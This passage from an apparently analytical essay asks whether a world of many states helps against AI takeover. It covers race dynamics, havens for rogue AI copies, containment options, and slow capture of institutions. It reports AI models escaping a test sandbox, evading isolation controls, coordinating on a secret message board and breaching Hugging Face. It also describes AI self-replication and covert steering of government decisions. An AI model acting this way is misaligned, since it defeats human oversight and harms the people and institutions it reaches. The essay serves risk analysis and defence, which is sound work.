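The model also keeps the attack time fixed, although an AI that keeps improving might learn to attack faster. Suppose an attack would take 60 days if the leader began preparing at once, but each 10 days of self-improvement halves that time. The leader could spend 20 days improving itself and then attack in 15, for a total of 35 days. A rival with a lag of 30 days and a defence time of 20 would be ready on day 50. That is early enough to survive if the attack takes 60 days, but 15 days too late if the leader improves first. Improving first would help the rival much less, because its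 task is already short. Even if its defence time also halved every 10 days, it could save only about one day.

A growing gap in capability could also make an existing defence useless. This cannot happen in the basic model, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reject Bostrom's claim that an acceleration late in takeoff would favour the leader. They accept that the shape of takeoff would matter if the chance of a successful attack depended on the two sides' relative strength. That assumption seems more realistic for a long conflict, in which the leader could keep finding unforeseen weaknesses in the rival's defence.

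Finally, the model allows only one attack. A leader that could keep trying would be more likely to break through, but some attacks work only once. Defenders can repair a software flaw after seeing it used, and a failed attack shows them who the enemy is. An AI with only one chance of surprise might wait until it could strike every dangerous rival at once, which would lengthen its attack time and give slower rivals longer to prepare.

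### Leads between developers in 2026

Of the three times in the model, only the lag has even a rough measurement today. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held the longest of these leads, at 98 days.

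The seven-week figure understates developers' leads, because a company often replaces its own model at the top. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, from September 2024 to June 2026. In seven of the 12 changes at the top, one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI held first place from 11 December 2025 until 9 June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 against 161.7 for OpenAI's best model. That last change is uncertain because the difference is well within the margin of error, and the Epoch analysis behind the seven-week figure still had the OpenAI model narrowly ahead.

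All 13 models came from American companies, so competition among them is weak evidence about lags between states. On the same list, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on its release in July 2026, 133 days after an American model first passed that score. Mistral Medium 3.5, released by the French company Mistral in April 2026, was about 16 months behind the first American model to pass its score. By this rough measure, China is a much more plausible second defender than France.

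States without a leading developer could use open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that users can run these models privately and adapt them. A state with enough computing power could therefore have an AI outside a leading developer's direct control, though that AI might share flaws with every other copy of the same model.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose weights are private, by a few months. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with its earlier estimate of three months and about 7 points. The lag can be longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI has found that the best open-weight models also consistently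 trail on cyber tasks, which are closer than furniture assembly to the abilities needed for attack and defence.

These lags measure how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score, which can make the follower look closer than it is. yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. The ECI record has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate closing an 8-point ECI gap would take about seven months.

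If a rival were four months behind, the leader would win with any attack that took less than four months, however quickly the rival could prepare its defence. Even if the rival were only seven weeks behind and needed just ten days to prepare, the leader would win if it could complete its attack in less than 59 days. A close commercial race may therefore leave plenty of time for a fast takeover. If an attack took a year, however, a rival four months behind would survive if it could prepare its defence within eight months.

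### Why these lags may change during rapid self-improvement

If AI progress sped up, the same lag in months would mean a much larger gap in ability. If AI improved ten times as quickly and open-weight models stayed four months behind, the 8-point gap would grow to about 80 points, more than twice the 36 points that separate GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5, released more than three years later. A rival that could defend itself against a leader 8 points ahead might have no chance against one 80 points ahead.

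The lag in months could change as well. Followers may keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The leader could lengthen the lag by no longer selling access to its best model, which would deprive followers of those answers, and by using the model to speed up its own research while competitors still relied on human researchers. A state that stole the leader's model and had the computers to run it might catch up within days, but it would then be relying for its defence on a copy of the AI it feared.

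Release dates may also be a poor guide to who is ahead, because a developer may have used a model internally for months before customers get it. If the most dangerous system never went on sale, public rankings might show a close race when one company was already far ahead.

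## What fragmentation does before any takeover attempt

A fast attack might defeat two hundred states as easily as one, but fragmentation can still affect whether anyone builds a hostile AI in the first place. Rivalry between states can make this more likely, because developers in a hurry take less care, or less likely, because states watch dangerous projects abroad and may try to stop them.

### Counting developers and counting states

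Suppose each developer independently has a 2 percent chance of producing a hostile system. The chance that at least one of *n* developers does so is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 9.6 percent for five developers and about 33 percent for twenty.

This risk depends on the number of developers rather than the number of states. Two hundred states that all bought their AI from one developer would face the 2 percent risk, while a world government that licensed twenty laboratories would face the 33 percent risk. The leading developers are American companies, so uniting the world's governments would not by itself reduce their number. A world government could merge or close them, but the American government could do that too.

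The calculation also depends on takeoff. If the first very capable AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, later developers never finish, so only the first system poses a risk. That risk is 2 percent whether there are five developers or twenty, unless competition makes them less careful. If takeoff is slow and many systems coexist, every developer adds its own risk.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition reduces care when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds. Capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is large, but a team can win by skipping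 precautions when *µ* is small.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The teams do not care who wins if *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one considers reducing it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is an extra risk of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the cost:

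*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Only the product of enmity and the number of teams matters for safety here. Twenty teams with an enmity of 0.1 are exactly as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1. A large number of friendly states could therefore be safer than a few hostile ones.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

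| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Its own capability | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

More teams and more enmity both increase the danger in this example. So does more information about the teams' capabilities, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. Its safety level is the gap between it and the second team, divided by the enmity, *e*. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI would cause a disaster 80 percent of the time.

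Extra teams can occasionally make the race safer. If *µ* is 4, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 4.7 percent with two teams and 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

The model understates the risk from a single project. It assumes that a lone team has no reason to skip precautions, because it has no rival to beat, and that complete precautions always work. A real project could misunderstand its own AI even without competitors. The model also leaves out commercial reasons to be careful. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, objected that an AI may need to be safe in some respects to be useful at all, and suggested adding a government regulator. Fragmentation would limit such a regulator, which could set a minimum level of safety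 for domestic teams but not for their foreign rivals.

### The unilateralist's curse

Fragmentation can be dangerous even if every state wants what is best for humanity. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each agent estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, the agent who most overestimates its value may go ahead while all the others hold back.

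Suppose that releasing an AI has a true value of −1, and that each state estimates this value with an independent error that follows a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1. A single state would wrongly judge the release to be good about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one state makes this mistake is about 50 percent with four states and 97 percent with twenty.

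Obeying national law does not solve the problem because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, where no international law applies, the nation with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. States could solve it without a world government by holding a majority vote and respecting the result, or by each requiring a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. Scientists showed this kind of restraint in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

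The same reasoning applies when any one agent can block something good. A treaty to halt dangerous AI development might fail because the state with the lowest opinion of it refused to ratify. This becomes more likely as the number of states that must ratify the treaty grows.

One objection is that unilateral action has often turned out well. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential to authority, which the curse partly offset. History is also a poor guide to irreversible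 events, such as a successful AI takeover.

Shared errors would weaken the curse. If all twenty states relied entirely on the same misleading safety test, the chance of a harmful release would stay at 16 percent.

### Rivals that inspect, deter and sabotage

Rival states may also prevent dangerous projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a system modelled on nuclear deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a model's training, launch cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb data centres. The expectation of sabotage should discourage states from trying.

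Rivals have a reason to act against a state's AI project whether or not they believe in AI takeover. If the project loses control of its AI, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, the state may use the AI to dominate its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the great powers already deter one another, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep this deterrence stable, it recommends that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

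This argument supports some fragmentation, since deterrence needs at least two states that can reach each other's data centres, but it does not support having two hundred states. In the example of five developers with a 2 percent risk each, rivals would have to catch and stop four in five hostile systems to bring the total risk down to the 2 percent of a single unwatched developer. With twenty developers, they would have to stop 19 in 20.

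*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates a world that relies on sabotage as having a high risk of war and a medium risk of losing control of AI, compared with low risks of both under an internationally coordinated halt. The paper also says that projects relying on this arrangement must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, but open enough for foreign governments to monitor and disrupt them. Monitoring and sabotage are probably feasible while training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but both would become harder if developers needed fewer.

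The unilateralist's curse applies to saboteurs too. Suppose a project has a true value of +1, and five rivals judge it with the same errors as before. The chance that at least one wrongly considers it harmful is about 58 percent, and a single attack may be enough to stop the project or start a war.

A world with only one AI project would avoid these dangers, but the project would have no outside critic. If its managers dismissed a warning sign, no competing laboratory could publish a contrary result and no foreign intelligence agency would raise the alarm. A government could create critics by law, such as auditors with the power to stop the project, but they might not remain independent, because they would answer to the same authority as the people they were auditing.

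### Arguments against racing

Advocates of racing argue that if AI will let one country dominate the world, each country should try to get it first. *Against racing to AGI* presents this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field.) The middle column below gives the game's payoffs. The right-hand column adjusts them by supposing, for illustration, that each country that races creates extra risk that lowers both countries' payoffs by 1.5.

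| Choice | Payoffs according to advocates of racing | Payoffs with the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −1.5 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −1 each |

With the extra risk, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back (3 rather than 2.5), but still does better to race if its rival races (−1 rather than −1.5). *Against racing to AGI* accepts that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but argues that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own choice affects what its opponent does.

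Much therefore depends on China's intentions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, judge that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. They warn that an American race could end with a rival overtaking the United States, a war, or humans losing control of AI. War could come through misjudgement, because AI is much harder to count than missiles and both sides might expect to win. A race might also push states to hand military decisions to AI. Some experts the paper cites are less worried. James Fearon, for example, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence.

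Moving quickly might also improve safety, because researchers may need very capable AI systems to learn how to control them, and the systems could do some of the research themselves. In that case, slowing AI development would also slow progress on safety. But moving quickly does not require a race between states, and a lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to use the extra time for precautions.

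### Calls for restraint and US-China talks in late 2026

Some leading developers now say they want to slow down. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could give a project outside critics even if there were no rival state. But an agreement on pace among American companies would leave their Chinese competitors free to continue.

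Later that month the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

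Such exchanges could reduce accidents by improving testing, but test results also reveal how capable each side's models are. In the earlier table for the race model, two teams with an enmity of 1 that know only their own capability have a 0.33 chance of disaster. If each team also knew the other's capability, the chance would rise to 0.42. If the talks also halved the enmity, the chance would fall to 0.23.

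Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation of the technology in a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit there. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the two presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

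Three days before the meeting, the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected. In the race model, a wider gap between the leading teams makes the leader more careful, while more enmity makes it less careful. Such restrictions may increase both the gap and the enmity. The commitments reported so far are to talk, share methods, send warnings and keep humans involved in military decisions. They do not give either country the right to inspect or halt the other's AI projects. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

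## Slow spread of rogue AI copies and the problem of havens

The strongest argument that political fragmentation is dangerous is that rogue AI copies can cross borders over a network, but police cannot cross them to seize the computers the copies run on. If one state removes copies more slowly than they multiply, they survive there however strict other states are. They can then spread abroad again and gather money and computing power for an eventual takeover.

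*Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that by the time a developer noticed its AI had escaped, the AI might have found refuge in a rogue state's data centre or be running on other computers that humanity would not turn off. The page is about a smarter-than-human AI, but the argument also applies to weaker systems, as long as they multiply faster than anyone removes them.

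The problem of havens arises only if takeoff is fairly slow. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?*, a question posted on an online forum, finds it plausible that in a fast takeoff the first seriously dangerous rogue AI would also be the last, because nobody could oppose it. It adds that AI may instead stay at a roughly human level for some time. Governments would then face many escaped systems that they could still fight.

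### A two-zone model

Suppose there are 1,000 rogue copies, and their number would grow by 5 percent a day if nobody removed any. Of these, 950 are in countries that remove 8 percent a day, and the other 50 are in a haven that removes only 1 percent a day. The rates are continuous, so *N* copies with growth rate *g* and removal rate *r* become *N* × e^((*g* − *r*)*t*) after *t* days. The number of copies shrinks by 3 percent a day in the strict countries and grows by 4 percent a day in the haven.

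| Day | Copies in strict countries | Copies in the haven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 40 | 286 | 248 | 534 |
| 80 | 86 | 1,227 | 1,313 |
| 100 | 47 | 2,730 | 2,777 |

The total falls for the first 38 days because the average removal rate starts at 7.65 percent a day, well above the growth rate. But the average falls as a growing share of the surviving copies is in the haven, and by day 72 the total is back to 1,000. Officials who watched only the total would think they were winning during the first 38 days.

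More effort in the strict countries would hardly change this. If they removed 20 percent of copies a day instead of 8, they would eliminate all their own copies, but the haven would still have 2,730 on day 100. If the haven removed 6 percent a day instead of 1, the number of copies there would fall from 50 to about 18 by day 100. Whether the copies survive therefore depends on the least effective jurisdiction, as in the weakest-link rule.

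Unification helps only if the unified authority removes copies faster than they multiply. If it removed 7.65 percent a day everywhere, about 71 copies would be left on day 100. But if it removed 4 percent a day, there would be 2,718, nearly as many as in the divided world, and they would be spread over the whole planet instead of concentrated in one country.

Reducing the number of copies that reach the haven mostly delays growth there. Fifty copies take 75 days to become 1,000, and one copy takes about 173. A single copy might also be removed before it has multiplied. If growth and removal are random events at these average rates, the chance that all its descendants eventually disappear is the removal rate divided by the growth rate, or 20 percent. With two copies, the chance falls to 4 percent.

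### Leaks from the haven and limits on its size

Now suppose that each day the copies in the haven also create new copies in the strict countries, equal to 1 percent of the number in the haven. The strict countries then have about 437 copies on day 100, instead of the 47 they would have if no copies crossed the border. The number in the strict countries eventually grows at 4 percent a day, the same rate as in the haven, even though these countries still remove copies faster than those copies multiply.

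This unlimited growth is unrealistic because every copy needs a computer. If the haven has room for only 500 copies, it fills on day 58. Without leaks, there would be 547 copies in the world on day 100, little more than half the original number. With leaks of 1 percent a day, the haven would send out five copies daily, and the number in the strict countries would settle at about 5/0.03, or 167, so the copies would survive indefinitely but would not be a growing threat.

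The limit might be much higher than 500. One comment in a discussion of *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, estimates that rogue AIs with human-level ability at many tasks would be so large that at most a few million copies could run. The limit can also rise. If the copies learned to run on half as much hardware, the haven could run twice as many, and its government or the copies themselves might buy more chips.

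The danger depends on what the copies can do as well as how many there are. Five hundred systems that can design weapons may be more dangerous than a million that can only send fraudulent emails. A population of constant size could still become a threat if its members became more capable.

### What a haven needs

For a haven to lead to a takeover, it must have three things:

- **Enough computing power.** Otherwise the copies can't become numerous or capable enough to threaten other countries.
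- **Reach beyond its borders.** The copies must be able to spread, trade, attack or influence people abroad. If they cannot, they control at most one country.
- **Protection from outside pressure.** In the example, foreign governments need to raise the haven's removal rate by only a little over four percentage points to make its population shrink.

Many careless states would fail at least one of these tests. A poor country with weak police might never notice rogue AI on its territory, but it probably has few advanced chips.

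Many of the world's data centres are in the United States. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), which catalogues 775 data-centre projects elsewhere, explains that American influence can extend to facilities abroad. If an American company runs a data centre in another country, the US government can claim authority over it, though the host country and the users' home countries may have claims as well. A state whose data centres are run by American companies might therefore find it hard to shelter rogue AI against the wishes of the United States. But a determined host government could still send soldiers to take over the building, despite any American legal claim.

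Great powers therefore probably meet all three conditions best. The United States and China have advanced AI industries, worldwide connections and nuclear weapons that deter an attack. They also have capable security services and a strong interest in removing rogue AI, but they might fail to do so if they did not recognise the danger or thought the copies were useful. Outsiders could do much less about such a haven than about one in a small state.

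North Korea is a different kind of possible haven because it has nuclear weapons and few legal ties to foreign companies. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that it has stolen billions of dollars through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that a rogue AI could use similar tactics to pay for more ambitious projects. A haven with little computing power might obtain some abroad this way, but copies running on foreign machines would lose the haven's protection.

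Lawfare compares illicit AI to illicit finance. Both involve assets that are hard to find or seize across borders, and both benefit when some jurisdictions have looser rules. As with tax havens, a government might tolerate rogue AIs because they bring in money. It might also have no legal reason to intervene, since rogue AIs could earn their income lawfully.

### Slow removal inside well-run states

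How quickly a state can remove rogue AI copies depends on the kind of computer they run on. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI confined to data centres would be fairly simple, but it would be much harder if the AI had spread widely across other hardware, such as personal computers. Governments would first have to find out which machines it was running on.

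If badly maintained personal computers could run the copies, they might have the same effect as a haven even in a world with a single government. The two-zone model would give the same results if its 50 copies were on such computers in every country instead of in one careless state. Political fragmentation would then explain little of the failure. However, personal computers are less powerful than data centres, so this depends on how small a dangerous AI can be.

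### Tests of self-replication

The best measurements of AI's ability to replicate come from RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations by the British AI Security Institute (AISI). Its tasks are simplified versions of what an AI would have to do to copy itself across the internet without help, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. They cover four abilities: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that define it), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping it running there.

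In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The best models did well on the early stages, which involve obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and keep access to them.

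A model that averages 60 percent on separate tasks may have a much lower chance of replicating, because it would have to succeed at every stage. If there were four stages, each with an independent 60 percent chance of success, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. In the real world, it would also have to avoid detection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considered models at that time unlikely to succeed there, and had seen no evidence of them trying to replicate spontaneously. AISI also warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in reality or that it would try. Newer models are much more capable, so the 2025 results are probably a poor guide to what AI can do now.

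In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, examined whether a company's own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to an event page on Meetup, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have avoided detection indefinitely. In terms of the two-zone model, they might have been able to start a population, but probably could not have kept the removal rate low.

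### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a test environment while the company was evaluating their cyber skills with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels, and compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal research model, comparable in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

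OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse what happened between 7 and 13 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), their 91-page report focuses on how the agents collaborated on a secret message board to carry out the attack.

The incident shows that agents can breach real security systems and cooperate without permission, but not that they can survive independently for long. To do that, they would have to obtain their own weights, run them on computers outside their developer's control, and keep those computers working while people tried to shut them down. METR and Redwood's analysis also covered only a week, which is too short to show whether a population of agents would last.

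The incident also showed how slowly people can respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. If escaped copies had been multiplying by 5 percent a day, their number would have nearly tripled in three weeks without a response. This happened at a leading American developer, so weak supervision is not limited to poor or lawless states. One lesson in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is that security controls should be independent of one another, which would make several of them less likely to fail from the same cause.

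### Containing or coercing a haven

Other states may not have to eliminate the copies in a haven. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. It argues that an AI can be allowed to survive during containment because an advanced AI needs data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity to operate worldwide, although some of these may be enough for it to survive in one region. Foreign governments might therefore leave a haven its data centres and power stations but cut its network connections and stop chip shipments.

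Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing containment before neutralising the AI would largely restore the original danger. In the example with a limit of 500 copies, the haven would start sending out five copies a day again as soon as its connections reopened. Other states would have to maintain the blockade for as long as the copies survived, even though it would harm their own trade and they would be tempted to assume that an AI showing no activity was gone.

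States could also try to get the haven to remove the copies itself. They might offer technical help, threaten sanctions, or bomb the data centres if it refused. Pressure is much more effective early. If the haven began removing 10 percent of its copies a day at the start, its population would fall from 50 to one in about 78 days. If it waited until day 100, it would have 2,730 copies and need another 158 days to get down to one. By then the copies might also have had time to make themselves useful to the government or bargain with it for protection.

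Gruetzemacher says that dealing with a globally entrenched AI would require either coordinating among states or violating the sovereignty of some. He proposes agreeing in advance on procedures for simultaneous shutdowns in several countries and for disconnecting infrastructure across borders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that people can still stop a system spread across many machines and jurisdictions if they can isolate its parts and coordinate their shutdown, but they must check that nothing keeps running after they disable individual components.

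Police forces have coordinated in this way against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took over the servers that controlled Emotet, one of the largest botnets, but it returned that November. Even this temporary success may be hard to repeat with AI, because botnets often need instructions from central servers, whereas each copy of an AI might be able to act by itself.

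Before governments can cooperate, they have to agree on who is attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They did not learn until the second round, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A major lesson was that the right international response depended on identifying the attacker. If the number of AI copies grew 5 percent a day, a week's delay would leave governments with about 42 percent more copies to remove. A government that blamed a rival state in the meantime might retaliate against a country whose help it needed.

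### Technical responses to a global spread

If copies had already spread worldwide, governments might have to consider much more destructive measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that there is no single off switch, and that researchers don't know whether people could stop an AI designed to evade them. Vermeer's RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three responses that the United States might be able to attempt alone at short notice.

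The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The damage is very uncertain because buildings would shield many computers, including those in large data centres. The pulses could also cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

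A less violent option is to shut down the internet. Governments could try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, or disconnect the exchange points where networks meet. Vermeer thinks governments couldn't physically disconnect the whole internet quickly enough to be useful, since there are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic. But a capable AI might keep communicating, and a shutdown would disrupt finance, public safety and industry.

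The third response is to use AI against the rogue copies. Vermeer considers one program that finds and deletes them, and another that copies itself rapidly to compete with them for computing power. Both ideas are speculative, and either program might escape control.

Vermeer concludes that none of these tools is likely to be reliable against an AI that has spread around the world, and that governments need to coordinate before a crisis. But his paper deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he expects to be better when the targets are known. His pessimism about a global outbreak therefore does not apply to a single haven at a known location, and is a reason to act while the copies are still concentrated.

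Disconnecting a haven is also a weakest-link problem, because a single neighbour that keeps its connections open can let the copies out. If a haven has five neighbours and each independently has a 90 percent chance of cutting its links, the chance that all five do so is only about 59 percent. An island that relies on a few undersea cables would be easier to isolate than a large country with many land borders.

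### When separate networks slow the spread

Fragmentation can help if states also have separate networks. In the example of a full haven of 500 copies, leaks of 1 percent a day kept the number of copies in the strict countries at 167. If barriers between networks cut the leaks to 0.1 percent a day, that number would settle at about 17. The barriers would help even more at the start of an outbreak, because states the copies had not yet reached would have time to fix the flaws that let them spread elsewhere.

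Barriers help only if the states behind them remove copies quickly. If separation made it harder to share warnings, and removal there fell from 8 to 5.5 percent a day, the smaller leaks would still sustain about 100 copies. If removal fell below 5 percent, a single copy that got through could start a growing population. The benefit is also limited if all the networks run the same software, because one flaw could compromise them all.

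Political fragmentation does not create such barriers automatically. Today's states share one internet, while a world government could divide its network into compartments and close the links between them during an outbreak. But an independent state can choose to disconnect without anyone else's permission, which a region could not do under a world government that failed to recognise the danger. For instance, Vermeer thinks the United States might be able to cut itself off from the rest of the world if its largest network companies all stopped announcing routes to their networks.

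A state has to disconnect early, because disconnecting does not remove the copies already on its territory. If it had 100 copies growing by 5 percent a day and removed 8 percent a day, it would need about five months to reduce them to one. If it removed only 4 percent a day, the number would double every 69 days, and the state would itself become a haven.

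## Gradual capture of institutions and the value of independent checks

Cutting network connections can contain a haven, but it does little against an AI already working inside the government that would have to order the cut. Fragmentation looks most useful against this kind of AI, because institutions it hasn't captured may be able to expose it and help the others recover. But people can also lose control of institutions without any AI trying to take it, and in that case the harm from competition between states may outweigh the benefit of their independence.

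### Two ways to lose an institution

When an AI gradually captures an institution as part of a plan, removing the AI helps the institution. Suppose a ministry's AI secretly steers contracts towards companies that will later give the AI computing power. If auditors discover the bias and remove the AI, the ministry works better without it.

No AI plans gradual disempowerment, so auditors would find no deception. A ministry that removed its AI would become slower and more expensive, and would face pressure to bring the AI back. Disempowerment can still end in a takeover, because AI systems that never sought power may come to make the most consequential decisions, pursuing targets that nobody really wants.

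### How free institutions expose and repair captured ones

Independent institutions make capture easier to notice because people can compare them. Suppose licensing offices in ten countries each approve about half of the applications from a certain type of company, and an AI that controls one office raises its rate to 55 percent. After 100 applications, the standard deviation of the approval rate from chance alone is 5 percentage points, so the increase could easily be chance. After 1,600 applications, it is only 1.25 points, so the increase is unlikely to be chance. If there were only one office in the world, nobody would know what a normal rate was.

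Comparing offices does not always show which ones an AI controls. Honest offices may have different rates because their laws differ, and a patient AI could keep its bias within that range. If AI systems controlled six of the ten offices, the four honest ones would look like the outliers.

Independent institutions can also refuse to cooperate with a captured one. A court can strike down a captured ministry's order, a parliament can withhold the ministry's budget, and a foreign government can stop sharing intelligence with it. These refusals reduce what the AI gains from each capture and give people time to investigate.

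Finally, free institutions can help restore a captured one by removing the AI, replacing the officials who protected it and reviewing past decisions. Courts and parliaments often have the legal power to do this within their own country. Foreign governments lack that power, and the captured government may ignore any evidence they publish, experts they lend or sanctions they impose. Repair is therefore probably slower across borders than within one country. But institutions in the same country often share suppliers and political leaders, so an AI that captures one may find it easier to capture the rest.

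### A model of capture and repair

A simple equation shows when repair can keep up. Let *x* be the share of institutions under AI control. Each year AI systems capture a fraction *a* of the free institutions. Free institutions restore captured ones at a rate of *r* times the free share, 1 − *x*, since there is less help available when fewer institutions are free. The yearly change in *x* is

d*x*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *x*) − *r*(1 − *x*)*x*.

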